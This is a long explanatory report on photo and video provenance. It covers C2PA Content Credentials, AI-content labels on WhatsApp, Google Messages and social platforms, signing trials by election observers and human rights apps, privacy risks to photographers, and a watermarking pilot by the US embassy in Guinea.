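Even a well-designed record would stay on the phones of everyone who received it. Alphonso and colleagues describe officials seizing phones to read people's conversations. If a seized phone held a picture of police beating someone, a signed time and phone model would make the picture more dangerous to the person who took it.

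An app could remove the location and keep the rest. Golaszewski and colleagues put a false location into a Pixel photo without breaking its signature, and the same weakness should let an app blank out the real one. But the time and the phone model may still be enough to identify someone in a small town.

The best arrangement is probably to keep stripping credentials by default and add a plainly named option, next to the picture-quality setting, to send a photo with its credentials. This would leave the decision to the sender, who is the one at risk. But people have to know the option exists, and someone who has just watched a bridge collapse is unlikely to look for it. An app could reduce that problem by keeping the original on the sender's phone and letting a receiver ask for the signed copy later.

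### What encryption prevents

Because private chats are end-to-end encrypted, WhatsApp can't scan a photo on its servers for an AI mark and label it, as a public platform can. Alphonso and colleagues write that WhatsApp can therefore intervene only through measures that don't depend on content, such as the forwarding limit. Telegram is different because its channels don't use end-to-end encryption by default.

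The receiver's phone could check a picture despite encryption. After decryption, the app has the whole file and could check a signed record against a trust list already on the phone, without sending anything to Meta.

Google already inspects messages this way to warn users about suspicious ones. The analysis runs entirely on the phone, and Google says that neither it nor any other company receives the content. If the user reports a message, Google gets the text. Checking a signature should be easier than recognising a scam because it is a fixed calculation that requires no judgement.

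Some checks would still need the internet. A phone may have to ask an issuer whether it has revoked a certificate. If each photo has its own certificate, that request can reveal which photo someone is looking at. Fetching a stored manifest from a server can reveal this too. A phone also can't run a watermark detector that a company keeps private.

People who defend encryption may distrust any software that examines messages on the phone. Governments have long asked for access to encrypted chats, and a tool that shows the receiver information about a picture could be updated to send that information to someone else. That is a reason to publish the code and keep the result on the device, but a weak reason to leave out the check, because WhatsApp must already decode every picture to display it.

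### What changed in 2026

WhatsApp's new AI label covers channels, which are public feeds that an administrator writes and followers read. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* (2026) explains that an administrator adds the label by holding a finger on a post and choosing "Add AI content label". All followers then see "AI content" on the post, and nobody can remove the label. WhatsApp may also detect AI content and add the label itself, which it can do because channel posts, unlike private messages, don't have end-to-end encryption.

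At the end of August, the label had reached only some beta testers. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* (2026) adds that some ordinary users might also have it, and that WhatsApp had not published a list of the countries covered. The app shows administrators a banner if their country requires labels. Mendes's *WhatsApp channel admins will soon get the ability to flag AI-generated media* (2026) connects the feature to the European Union's transparency rules, which took effect in August. Followers in Lagos or Lima may therefore never see the label on local channels unless WhatsApp extends it to countries that don't require it.

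The administrator's label also doesn't apply to private chats, groups or statuses (temporary posts that people share with their contacts), where much of the trouble happens. Alphonso and colleagues describe how right-wing groups in Kolhapur, in western India, used WhatsApp statuses in June 2023 to organise a protest that targeted the city's Muslims, and violence broke out. The limit is partly a matter of principle, since few people want a company or a court policing family chats. Brazil's election rules also treat private messages differently from public posts.

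Where the label does apply, it relies mostly on administrators being honest, and one who posts a fake image of a bridge to cause panic won't mark it as AI. The duty may also be too broad, because it covers media edited with any AI tool, even for small improvements. A real photo of the bridge with the noise cleaned up would get the same permanent label as an invented one.

Google Messages, by contrast, has shown Content Credentials on photos, videos and sound recordings in its Android app since early September 2026. To see them, the user holds a finger on the message, taps "Info" and scrolls to "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). The entry can show that a file came from a camera or microphone and whether later edits used AI. If the record is unclear about AI edits, the app reports that AI tools may have edited the file.

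This feature serves both purposes of provenance, and it works in private conversations. A woman with a Pixel could show her brother that her bridge photo came from a camera, and he wouldn't need a Pixel to read the record, but the sender's app has to leave the record in place. Sood notes that the web version lacks the feature and that nothing appears for files without credentials.

Google Messages comes with most of the leading Android phones, according to PhoneArena, so it can reach a great many people in India, Brazil and Africa. The main obstacle is that they mostly chat on WhatsApp, and the feature can't read a picture in another app. Pasting a Google Photos link into a WhatsApp chat is a partial way round this, because Google keeps the credentials visible on pictures shared through that service. But the receiver would have to leave the chat, use ordinary data and trust a link, which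 advice about scams warns against.

### Public platforms do better, but not well

Companies that run public social networks can see every post, so encryption doesn't stop them from checking for AI content. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has twice tested whether Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube label AI content.

For an audit published in October 2025, Indicator's staff made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators.

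For the March 2026 audit, Indicator created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The IPTC then looked into why so many labels were still missing. OpenAI and Google put the AI mark in a C2PA manifest, while Meta uses an older field in the photo's ordinary metadata, and each platform looks only for certain versions of the mark.

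| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised, according to the IPTC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's marks, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's marks, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's content, but not Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's images |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some of Meta's images, and apparently no C2PA manifests |

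LinkedIn and Pinterest tied at two-thirds but missed content from different AI companies, which fits a test with similar amounts of content from each company. This failure is fairly encouraging because the marks were in the files, and a platform could have found them by reading one more format. The IPTC advises AI companies to write both formats. Indicator also found that results depended on the device used for the upload, which is harder to explain and would matter a good deal if older phones did worse.

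Both audits used content from large companies that have promised to mark it, and nobody tried to remove the marks, so the results are close to the best case. The audits also tested only one kind of protection. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. A platform could therefore know that the bridge photo came from a real camera without telling users.

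A platform's label also stays on the platform. If TikTok marks a video as AI-generated and someone saves it and sends it to a WhatsApp group, the group gets the video without the label, because the label is part of TikTok's page, not the file.

### Almost no signed photos on news sites

Even a photo that has never passed through social media or a messaging app is unlikely to have a manifest. The IPTC's Metawatch project regularly collects images from news publishers' websites and checks them for manifests. *C2PA content credentials* reports that on 1 July 2026 the project found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. The count doesn't cover WhatsApp, Instagram or any other social network, so it doesn't measure how often those apps strip manifests. It also doesn't distinguish images that lost a manifest from images that never had one, and the second group is probably much larger.

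Four of the 15 signed images came from the IPTC's site. Six of the other 11 were on sites in Mauritania, Chad, Cameroon and Nepal, but the list of signers suggests this isn't good news for poorer countries. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, the IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva, a design tool, two. No camera or phone maker had signed any. Most of the signed images outside the IPTC's site were therefore probably illustrations made with ChatGPT, which editors had published without removing the provenance record.

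One of the 15 had a valid signature, but its hash no longer matched. The IPTC says this usually happens when the service that delivers a website's images recompresses them.

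## Election observers in Venezuela try signing apps

The Carter Center, an American non-profit that observes elections around the world, tried signing apps during its 2024 mission to Venezuela. An observer's photo of a locked polling station is useful only if people believe it, and in a country as divided as Venezuela many people have a reason not to. Ingo Boltz, who supported the mission and helps the Center plan its work on AI and elections, described the trial in the Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions*. The paper is an insider's account, but most of it is about things that went badly.

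### The trial

The Center ruled out signing cameras because they cost too much. It chose two phone apps, a commercial one from companies involved in C2PA and a free, open-source one from the human rights field. It installed both on work phones it supplied and trained its staff and observers to use them side by side. Boltz doesn't name either app. The open-source one could store its proof as a C2PA manifest inside the photo or as separate files packed with the photo in a ZIP archive, which is consistent with ProofMode, described below.

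Observers need to photograph events at polling stations quickly, but a signing app takes time to get ready after the phone wakes, even if it was the last app open. Staff often used the phone's ordinary camera instead, so those photos had no signature.

Some apps needed an internet connection to work properly, and some cut off long videos. Others kept photos only on the phone, so observers had to send them to headquarters themselves and could damage the credentials in the process. Messaging apps destroyed the credentials, as did saving a photo to an iPhone's camera roll or importing it into Windows Photos. Email attachments and cloud storage usually kept them intact. Boltz therefore prefers apps that upload to private storage, and warns that some apps share uploads with all their users.

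No app could sign with the Carter Center's own certificate, so a viewer could learn which app had produced a picture but not that one of the Center's observers had taken it. The Center could have added its own signature afterwards with C2PA's free software, but decided against it. Boltz reasons that people who distrust the Center would also distrust its signature, and that people who trust the Center don't need one. That is mostly right, but if someone circulated a doctored version of a photo, a signature on the original would help the Center show which copy was its own.

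Publishing the photos was no easier. In 2024, LinkedIn and TikTok were the only big platforms that kept and displayed credentials, and they did so only in a limited way. The Center could display credentials on its own website by adding code, but not in PDFs, which observers often use for their reports. Sites for checking credentials gave inconsistent results, and some failed to show the location or date correctly. Microsoft's and Adobe's sites also warned that the open-source app's credentials had an "unknown" origin, because its certificate wasn't on their approved lists. These warnings might well have made readers who checked a photo more suspicious of it.

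### What one pilot can show

Boltz doesn't say how many observers took part, how many photos they signed or how many signatures reached headquarters intact, so the account shows that these obstacles exist but not how common they are. It also doesn't show whether credentials make a mission more credible, because nobody tested whether people who doubted a photo changed their minds after seeing its record.

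The findings about obstacles probably apply to other people, because the Center's observers had unusually good support, with suitable phones, training and a headquarters to send files to. If they still went back to the ordinary camera, the woman photographing the collapsed bridge almost certainly would too.

Counting photos at each stage would have made the trial much more useful. Suppose observers took 1,000 photos, 300 of them with a signing app, and 200 arrived with valid credentials. The mission would know that 700 photos were never signed and 100 lost their valid credentials in transit, so a faster app would help more than better file handling. Measuring persuasion would take a separate experiment, in which supporters of both sides saw the same photos with and without credentials.

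The main dispute in Venezuela was over the vote count. After the vote, the opposition published copies of the tally sheets that voting machines had printed, and the government called them forgeries. Even a perfect signing system would have had little bearing on this dispute, because a signed photo of a polling station doesn't show how many votes a machine counted.

### What has improved since 2024

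The Pixel 10's camera app signs photos by default, which removes the start-up problem. An observer mission that supplies its own phones could now buy Pixel 10s.

The Creator Assertions Working Group, a separate body, has written rules for identity assertions that partly address the certificate problem. An organisation can sign an identity assertion with its own certificate, inside a manifest that the app signs as a whole. That is roughly what the Center wanted, if capture apps support it. Some news organisations already sign under their own names. The IPTC keeps a list of verified publishers whose first participants included the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, though their certificates are for published material and don't show who held the camera.

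The change log in Docs.rs' *proofmode 0.9.0* shows that in February 2026 ProofMode's developers added support for attestation services from Apple and Google, which help a server check that a request comes from a genuine copy of an app. The Guardian Project's *Proofmode and C2PA* describes test support for version 2 of the C2PA standard, using software developed with Adobe. It also lists tools for making self-signed certificates on the phone. Checkers would still report those certificates as untrusted, so better software alone doesn't remove the warning the Center saw.

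### Getting a trusted certificate

The trust list contains certificate issuers, not apps. An app that passes C2PA's conformance programme joins a separate list of approved products and can get a certificate from a listed issuer. None of this existed at the time of the Venezuelan trial, when checking sites relied on an interim list that C2PA describes as internally maintained and unofficial.

C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* reported in February 2026 that C2PA's public Verify site was still using that list and would switch later. Until it does, an app with a certificate from a newly approved issuer might pass C2PA's evaluation and still appear as unknown on the site.

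To apply, developers submit a form, then the same legal agreement and security documents that phone makers have to provide. C2PA also evaluates whether the app's manifests follow the specification. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), the programme initially accepted developers' own statements about their security and planned to move towards independent checks.

A developer whose app passes receives a conformance letter to take to a certificate issuer. SSL.com's *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* explains that the company then checks the developer's business registration, whether the organisation is operating, whether it has authorised contacts, and the app itself before issuing the certificate.

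The certificate can be free through SSL.com's one-year offer, but the company's pages list different numbers of included time-stamps. One lists 2,500, while the company's guide and *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, an article by its chief executive, Grove, list 10,000. Forty observers taking 25 photos a day would use 10,000 time-stamps in ten days, while an app with 5,000 users who each took two photos a day would use them all on the first day.

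For a small non-profit, the work around the certificate probably costs more than the certificate itself. Someone has to read the legal agreement, write the security documents and keep up with new versions of the standard. SSL.com sells templates and expert help with this as part of its premium service. Independent checks would add another cost once they are introduced. A group could try to become its own issuer, but Truepic's *The only way for scaled enterprises to get C2PA certificates* puts the set-up cost at five to six figures. Truepic sells the alternative, so it has a reason to make this sound expensive.

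Grove writes that certificates should be as available to a developer working in a spare room as to a platform with a huge budget. But SSL.com's own guide requires a registered organisation, so that developer has to register one first. Registering can be impossible or dangerous in a country that bans or harasses human rights groups.

C2PA approves particular products, which also creates a difficulty for open-source developers. Activists value open code because they can inspect and adapt it, but if a group in Bukavu added a Swahili menu to an approved app and compiled its own version, it would presumably have to get that version approved separately or persuade the original developers to adopt the change.

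Some barrier is still necessary to keep forgers out. A donor could pay for one approved signing service for several human rights apps to share. The Guardian Project already lists signing services among ProofMode's products. A shared service would spread the cost, but it would also give a government one place to demand records of who had signed what.

### Apps built for human rights work

ProofMode, Tella and eyeWitness to Atrocities all add evidence to pictures on ordinary phones, but each relies on different people to keep that evidence safe.

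| | ProofMode | Tella | eyeWitness to Atrocities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence added | Signature, sensor data, records with outside notaries | Location and device data, if the user turns this on | Time, place and device data, plus a hash made at capture |
| Where the files go | Wherever the user sends them | The server of the organisation running the project | A secure server that LexisNexis hosts |
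| Protection for the user | Signature under a pseudonym | Encrypted files, hidden from the main gallery | Changeable icon, quick deletion, anonymous upload |

ProofMode comes closest to Content Credentials, because anyone who receives the file can check it. The Guardian Project, WITNESS and the design group Okthanks have developed it since 2013. According to Starling Lab's *ProofMode Authentication*, photographers in Kharkiv, Ukraine, used a modified version of the Signal messaging app that sent ProofMode's data with the pictures. They photographed schools regularly to show that soldiers weren't using them. Modifying the app kept the data from being stripped, which is feasible for a small team but not for ordinary WhatsApp users.

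Tella gives more weight to concealment. Its privacy policy says it may use sources including Wi-Fi, GPS, the accelerometer and the barometer, but it collects location and device data only if the user turns on an option. An earlier design shows how concealment and verification conflict. WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn’t happen* (2019) describes how Tella once let people use either its own camera or the phone's default one. Both recorded the extra data, but the default camera left it unencrypted on the phone, so the more familiar camera was more dangerous to use if police searched the phone.

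eyeWitness is the least open of the three. The International Bar Association founded it in 2015, its code is closed, and its team advises people to get in touch before using it on a mission. The app computes a hash of each photo at capture, the server checks it after the upload, and the system then records everyone who opens the file. Judges can get the original from the archive, so it doesn't matter that a copy on WhatsApp has lost its data.

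That design also works on cheap phones. AppWisp, an app directory, lists eyeWitness as running on Android 6.0, which came out in 2015, and ProofMode needs only Android 7.0. Neither needs the kind of chip that C2PA's Level 2 requires. With eyeWitness, a court is asked to trust an organisation in London as well as the phone.

### Mass graves in a Congolese court

In May 2012, fighters from the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group in eastern Congo, attacked two villages in South Kivu. They killed 14 people in Lumenje and, nine days later, about 30 in Kamananga, according to *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*, a report by the news site JusticeInfo. In 2018 a mobile military court sitting near the villages convicted two of the group's commanders of murder and torture as crimes against humanity and sentenced them to life in prison.

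The court saw photos and video that investigators had taken with eyeWitness. In July 2017, a lawyer on the case filmed mass graves in the villages after training from WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights. Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes* describes the trial as the first in any court to admit images from the app. International counsel on the case wrote that article, but JusticeInfo independently reported that this was a first for a Congolese trial of mass crimes.

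The lawyer filmed the graves five years after the killings. The app could help show that the video came from that place on that day and that nobody had changed it, but it couldn't show who had filled the graves. Linking the graves to the two commanders took other evidence. For a crime against humanity, prosecutors also have to prove a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which one video can hardly do.

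Several things made the footage useful in court. Its custody record let the lawyers account for the file from the village to the courtroom. They also knew which facts the law required them to prove and filmed with those in mind. Advisers lived in Congo throughout the case and worked with local lawyers, who didn't have to wait for foreign experts to fly in. The team kept the video for the court cheap and simple so that Congolese groups could make the next one themselves.

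The images also helped the judges picture places they might never see. Guy Mushiata of TRIAL International, a Swiss group that supported the victims, recalls in WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* that the atmosphere in the room changed dramatically when the video played. Nobody can say whether the verdict would have been different without the video. The Just Security article, written by people with good reason to praise the technology, says that photos and video alone will never be enough for a successful prosecution. It also warns that the defence needs enough expertise to question this kind of evidence.

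Although the eyeWitness app is free to copy, this help is hard to expand because it needs trained lawyers, and the permanent team has only five people. In ten years, people made more than 85,000 recordings with the app, and reviewers spent over 55,000 hours on visual evidence, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence* (2025). If all that time went on those recordings, each took an average of nearly 40 minutes. The work led to 104 legal dossiers.

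### How a signed photo can identify someone

Some of the data in a signed photo, such as the time, location and phone model, also appears in ordinary metadata. But anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so a photographer confronted with it by the police can say it is false. A signature makes that denial much less believable, so it strengthens the photo both as evidence of a beating and as evidence against the person who recorded it.

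A manifest can identify people through less obvious details than reused certificates and identity assertions. The app's name can narrow down who took the photo if few people use the app. A thumbnail from before an edit may still show a face that the photographer later blurred. Outside the file, a time-stamping service receives only a hash, but it can log the internet address that sent it. Once the photo is public, someone with that log could match the photo to the address.

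The safest approach is not to record the data. A photographer can turn off location, and software can use a fresh certificate for every picture, as the Pixel 10 does. C2PA also suggests that developers could encrypt an assertion, such as one describing the camera, so that only people with the key can read it.

C2PA also lets an editor remove some assertions after signing, which it calls redaction. The signed claim contains only a hash of each assertion, so software can delete the location, keep its hash and record the deletion in a new manifest without invalidating the original signature. However, an attacker could recover deleted text that is easy to guess. If the text was one of 500 village names, the attacker could hash all 500 and look for a match. The standard therefore lets software mix random data into an assertion before hashing it. The hard binding and the list of actions can't be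 removed because a manifest requires them.

More ambitious methods would hide the signer altogether. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, imagines a photographer who documents abuses and wants to show that she works with a news agency without revealing who she is. The agency doesn't want to know either, because a government could force it to identify her. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else, could show that one of the agency's 300 registered photographers signed the picture. Udit (2026), in *Who took this photo?*, describes a similar case of a journalist photographing protests in Belarus, and notes that such methods are complex and many tools don't support them yet.

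### What WITNESS and the World Privacy Forum warn about

In July 2026 WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which sets out seven invented scenarios in which provenance data harms people. The scenarios show how such harm could happen, but not how often it does. WITNESS itself helped develop ProofMode and belongs to C2PA, and at the launch one of its managers called provenance a key tool for rebuilding trust.

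Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of the scenarios at length. In one, a filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs editing software. By default, the software attaches these details to everything she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in a menu she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but her name is attached to it.

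In another scenario, a human rights organisation takes much more care. It removes its staff's identities from footage of a war zone, but signs the footage with the same tool it uses elsewhere. In safer countries it publishes under its own name, so its public archive shows which tool it uses. Government analysts match the tool's signature in the anonymous footage to the archive. They can then identify the source because they already know where the organisation has people and few others in the region use that tool.

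Techdirt also quotes WITNESS's warning that a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. The government wouldn't have to change the C2PA standard to do this. India already calls for identifiers in AI-made media, though these are meant to identify the tool. WITNESS thinks the more likely near-term danger is a well-meaning regulator who requires credentials without understanding what they can reveal.

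Viewers can leave traces too. If a checking tool has to contact a server, the server can log who looked at which picture or video, from where and when. Someone checking a video of a massacre might not want that recorded.

The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, reached similar conclusions from the technical documents and interviews with developers. Its report, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), describes how C2PA removed references to identifiable people from its core standard in January 2024. The Creator Assertions Working Group first met a month later, partly to continue that work, and by September it had approved its own identity specification. The core standard became more private, but products can still combine it with the identity specification. Products may also override C2PA's advice that people should choose whether to use credentials.

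Kaye and Dixon add that software may treat missing credentials as a reason to doubt a photo, which would weaken the most obvious protection, not signing. They also point out that only members of C2PA's steering committee can approve its final specifications, and that membership costs $27,000. They finished their research in mid-2025 and didn't review the conformance programme, so their work doesn't cover safeguards that depend on it.

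### C2PA's reply

C2PA answers that its core standard doesn't attribute content to individuals or organisations, to protect privacy as far as possible. It says some communities are developing extensions that do, and that people in those communities understand the risks of revealing who made something. The filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario is a counterexample, because she doesn't know that the risk applies to her, even though her industry may understand it.

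C2PA also published its own assessment of possible harms, drawing on WITNESS's consultations. The *Initial Adoption Assessment* gives the tracking of viewers a high rating on four of five scales. It also lists searches for everything recorded within a certain area as a significant concern, because C2PA expects journalists to use them. A journalist might search for every photo of a flood, and the police could use the same kind of search to find everyone who filmed a protest.

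Time-stamps reduce viewers' exposure, because a checker that finds one in the file doesn't have to contact the issuer about the certificate each time someone opens the photo. But the photographer's app may have to contact the time-stamping service, which shifts some of that exposure to her. The Pixel 10 avoids this by making its own time-stamps.

The technical safeguards are good where products use them, and the Pixel's design hides much more than the standard requires. But phone makers, app developers and governments make most of the choices, and a photographer can't easily tell what they chose. Boltz expected that anyone who wanted to stay anonymous would have to configure their phone correctly, which is a lot to ask of someone at a protest.

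### Whether those who need proof most risk most

People who need stronger proof generally also face more danger from signing, because both the need and the danger come from having a powerful opponent. A shopkeeper disputing a delivery needs only modest proof and risks little by signing. Someone who films soldiers shooting a prisoner needs very strong proof, since the army will call the video fake and may come looking for them.

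A rare app makes this worse. AppBrain, which tracks Android apps, counts about 14,000 downloads of ProofMode in all and 81 in the latest 30 days it covers. Suppose 2% of the total, or 280 people, were in one country, and 70 of them still used the app. If ten of those 70 lived in the city where somebody filmed the shooting, police who learned the app and the city from the file would have ten people to question, rather than the thousands who own an ordinary camera.

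Having a capture app can be dangerous even before the user publishes anything. WITNESS noted in 2019 that some people avoid these apps because the authorities might find one on their phone. A disguised icon helps against a quick search at a checkpoint, but probably not against a forensic examination.

Some of this risk exists even without signing. A video can reveal who filmed it through a reflection, a voice or the view from a particular window, and a seized phone usually contains enough to identify its owner. Signing by default would reduce the risk of using a rare app, since a signature reveals little when almost every phone adds one.

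For now, the best option is probably for a witness to send the signed original only to an organisation she trusts and publish a copy without credentials. A court can then check the original, as the one in South Kivu did. The public would have to trust the organisation that the copy is authentic, and the witness might still have to come forward. As openDemocracy's *A rights-based approach to technology* points out, courts and similar bodies have never let witnesses testify without identifying themselves to some authority. But she could choose when to do that and whom to tell. A law that required credentials for publishing would take away much of that choice.

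## A US embassy in Guinea watermarks its photos

The election observers in Venezuela found that signed photos often lost their records before readers saw them. At the end of April 2025, the US embassy in Conakry, the capital of Guinea, began hiding watermarks in photos it posted on Facebook so that people could find the signed record again after Facebook had removed it.

Guinea is a French-speaking country in West Africa where just over 20% of people were active on social media in January 2025. Embassy staff had heard of C2PA, but signed records alone were of little use to them because most Guineans who followed the embassy did so through Facebook. When they learned that a C2PA group was adding watermarks to the standard, they approached Digimarc, an American watermarking company that has long helped central banks deter counterfeiting. The two main accounts of the pilot both come from people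 who promote the technology. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks* (2025) is an interview with Dom Guinard, who advises Digimarc and co-chairs the C2PA group. Digimarc's *Safeguarding Public Trust Thanks to C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (2025) is a company blog post.

Early in 2025, deepfake videos had put France's ambassador and some of Guinea's politicians into embarrassing scenes. Another video, which spread widely, falsely claimed that American troops were teaching Guinea's security forces to attack civilians. The pilot would have done little about any of these, because the embassy marked only still photos. It was preparing for doctored photos of its own officials.

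It isn't clear whether the embassy had ever encountered a manipulated image. Guinard says that it had "a few incidents where content was counterfeited", but Digimarc wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet detected a manipulated embassy image. Both could be right if the incidents involved something other than photos or happened after Digimarc's post.

The accounts also differ on which photos the embassy marked. The post says the embassy marked all images of US officers shared on social media, and a later Digimarc page says it marked all embassy images. Guinard says it didn't mark every image and concentrated on those showing diplomats and officials. Guinard's account is the least flattering and probably the most accurate.

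### How a checker finds the lost record

A watermark that leads back to a signed record is a soft binding. Before the embassy posts a photo, software hides an identifier in the pixels, writes a manifest that mentions the watermark, and signs it. One copy of the manifest goes into the file and another into an online store, which C2PA calls a manifest repository. Facebook then discards the copy in the file. A checker can recover the other one in four steps:

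1. It reads the identifier from the pixels.
2. It sends the identifier to the store, which returns the matching manifest.
3. It verifies the signature on the manifest.
4. It compares the photo with the one that the manifest describes.

The last step is difficult because Facebook has compressed the photo, so its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. C2PA suggests comparing fingerprints instead. A fingerprint is a short summary of how a picture looks, and it barely changes when an app compresses the picture. One simple kind shrinks the picture to 64 grey squares and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. A compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three of the 64 digits, and an unrelated photo in about 32. A checker could accept up to ten differences.

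The fingerprint protects against a forger who copies the watermark from a real embassy photo onto a fake. The copied identifier would fetch a genuine manifest, but the fingerprint in that manifest wouldn't match the fake. C2PA makes the fingerprint optional and recommends also checking the match by eye, for instance against a thumbnail in the manifest. Digimarc's post and the interview don't explain how the embassy's page makes the comparison.

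Soft binding can also expose a swapped record. In C2PA's example, a man takes an old video of civil unrest, replaces its manifest with his own, and presents the video as new. A news producer looks up the video and finds the original manifest, which has an earlier time-stamp. The NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, calls the combination of signed metadata, watermark and fingerprint "Durable Content Credentials" in guidance written with Australian and other agencies.

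| What happened to the photo | What the checker finds |
| --- | --- |
| Facebook removed the manifest | The stored copy |
| Someone resized or compressed it | The stored copy, if the damage is mild |
| Someone attached a different manifest | The original as well, if the checker looks for it |
| Someone edited a small part of it | The stored copy, which may mislead |
| The embassy never marked it | Nothing |
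| The store has closed | Nothing |

### What the watermark can't show

Small edits are a serious weakness. Suppose a forger changes the words on a small banner in a genuine photo of the ambassador at a ceremony. The watermark may well survive in the rest of the picture, and the edit might change one of the 64 digits in the fingerprint, or none. The checker would then find a genuine embassy record for a doctored photo. A careful user could compare the photo with the stored thumbnail, but the banner might be too small to read there. Digimarc's post says that users can confirm that a photo "has not been altered". That claim is too strong for a copy from Facebook, because only the hard binding can show that a photo is unaltered, and Facebook has broken the binding.

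A forger who makes a new image from scratch leaves no watermark to find. How strongly a missing watermark suggests a fake depends on how many of its real photos the embassy marks. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 supposed embassy photos are fake, and 95% of watermarks survive sharing. If the embassy marks every photo, 45 real photos and all 100 fakes will have no detectable watermark, so a photo without one has a 69% chance of being fake. If it marks only half, about 470 real photos will have no detectable watermark, and the chance falls to about 17%. This suggests that marking mainly the photos of officials makes a missing watermark much less useful for spotting fakes.

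Some of the most important embassy news doesn't show an official's face. Traoré (2026) reported in *Visas américains* that from 1 August 2026 the embassy would no longer process non-immigrant visa applications, and that Guineans would have to apply in Dakar, Senegal. A fake visa notice could cost a family the price of a trip abroad. If the embassy posts such notices as unmarked graphics, people can't use its checking page to tell a real one from a fake.

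### Checking a photo on a phone

The embassy explained the process through a press release and a Facebook campaign called "Vérifier avant de partager" (Verify Before You Share). It also printed its logo and the address of the checking page on each protected photo.

A Guinean who sees one of these photos in the Facebook app has to notice the web address in it, which she probably can't tap because it is part of the picture. She then has to save the photo, open a browser, type in the address and upload the photo from her gallery. The page shows whether the photo came from the embassy. If the photo has valid credentials from somebody else, the page shows that they are valid but that the embassy didn't publish it. The embassy asked for this message. The page checks only for Digimarc's watermarks, so it would miss a record that could be recovered only through another company's watermark.

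On a computer, a browser extension such as Digimarc's saves most of this work, but mobile browsers don't easily allow extensions. Digimarc also has an app that reads watermarks through a phone's camera. It doesn't help when the photo is on the same phone, though a friend could point a second phone at the screen.

The printed address reminds people to check the embassy's genuine photos, which least need checking, but a fake without the logo carries no reminder. A forger can also copy the logo and address onto a fake, and some people will take them as proof and skip the check. Worse, the forger could print the address of an imitation checking page that approves every photo.

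Guineans can check a photo more simply by looking for it on the embassy's Facebook page. This requires no upload and covers everything the embassy posts there, watermarked or not. The watermark is more useful for an old photo buried under hundreds of others, or for one reprinted in a newspaper. It can also show when the photo was made and whether someone edited it with AI. For an ordinary recent fake, the Facebook page is probably the better test.

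### What a check costs

Digimarc doesn't appear to have published how much data its page uses. Saving the photo might take 200 KB, uploading it another 200 KB, and loading the page a few megabytes, depending partly on whether the phone has to download the software that reads the watermark. The total is probably less than five megabytes, which is about what one song uses, according to a guide from the GSMA (2022), the mobile operators' trade body.

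Broadband Genie's *Global Mobile Data Price League 2026* (2026), which compared tariffs in July, put Guinea's average price at $2.11 per gigabyte and ranked it 193rd of 234 places, from cheapest to most expensive. At that price, a check would cost about one US cent, compared with about a quarter of a cent in Senegal and 0.03 cents in India.

Many people in Guinea pay less than the average for data. An advertisement for the mobile network Orange in Guinéenews' *Plus de volume la nuit, au même prix !* (2026) offers 200 MB of night-time data for 1,000 Guinean francs, or 25 francs (about 0.3 cents) per check. The reseller Bitrefill's *Orange Data Refill* page lists an ordinary 500 MB pass for 6,400 francs, or 64 francs per check.

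Someone who has run out of data can't buy just enough for one check, though. They would have to buy a whole pass, which costs about 11 cents for the night pass or 74 cents for the ordinary one. So would anyone whose bundle covers only Facebook and WhatsApp, because the checking page is on the open web.

Still, for most people the effort probably matters more than the money. Saving, typing and uploading might take two minutes, and a person scrolling through Facebook can pass fifty pictures in that time. Nobody outside the embassy and Digimarc seems to know how many people have used the tool. Guinard mentions "positive comments" on the embassy's social media but gives no number of visits or uploads. Digimarc's *Explore Solutions for Government* page still advertises the tool without usage figures, which the company would probably have published by now if they were impressive. The new provenance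 tools it announced in May 2026 are aimed at businesses that use AI agents (Digimarc, 2026).

The pilot could be useful even if few people use it. If a radio presenter in Conakry checks one photo and announces the result, thousands of people learn the answer without uploading anything, including some who have never used Facebook. The useful figure is therefore the number of journalists who used the page while a disputed photo was spreading.

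### Whom the scheme protects

Watermarking helps the embassy most. The embassy can show that a photo is its own, and it can point to a missing watermark when it denies publishing a forged one. That denial is weaker if the embassy sometimes publishes photos without the watermark.

The watermark gives ordinary Guineans some protection against fake embassy photos, but it doesn't help them prove that their own photos are real. Suppose a woman photographs a guard hitting someone in the queue outside the embassy. She has no access to the watermarking tool, and her phone almost certainly doesn't sign photos. A sceptic who uploads her picture to the checking page won't find the embassy's watermark. The embassy could truthfully say that the photo isn't one of its own, and some people would take that to mean the photo is fake.

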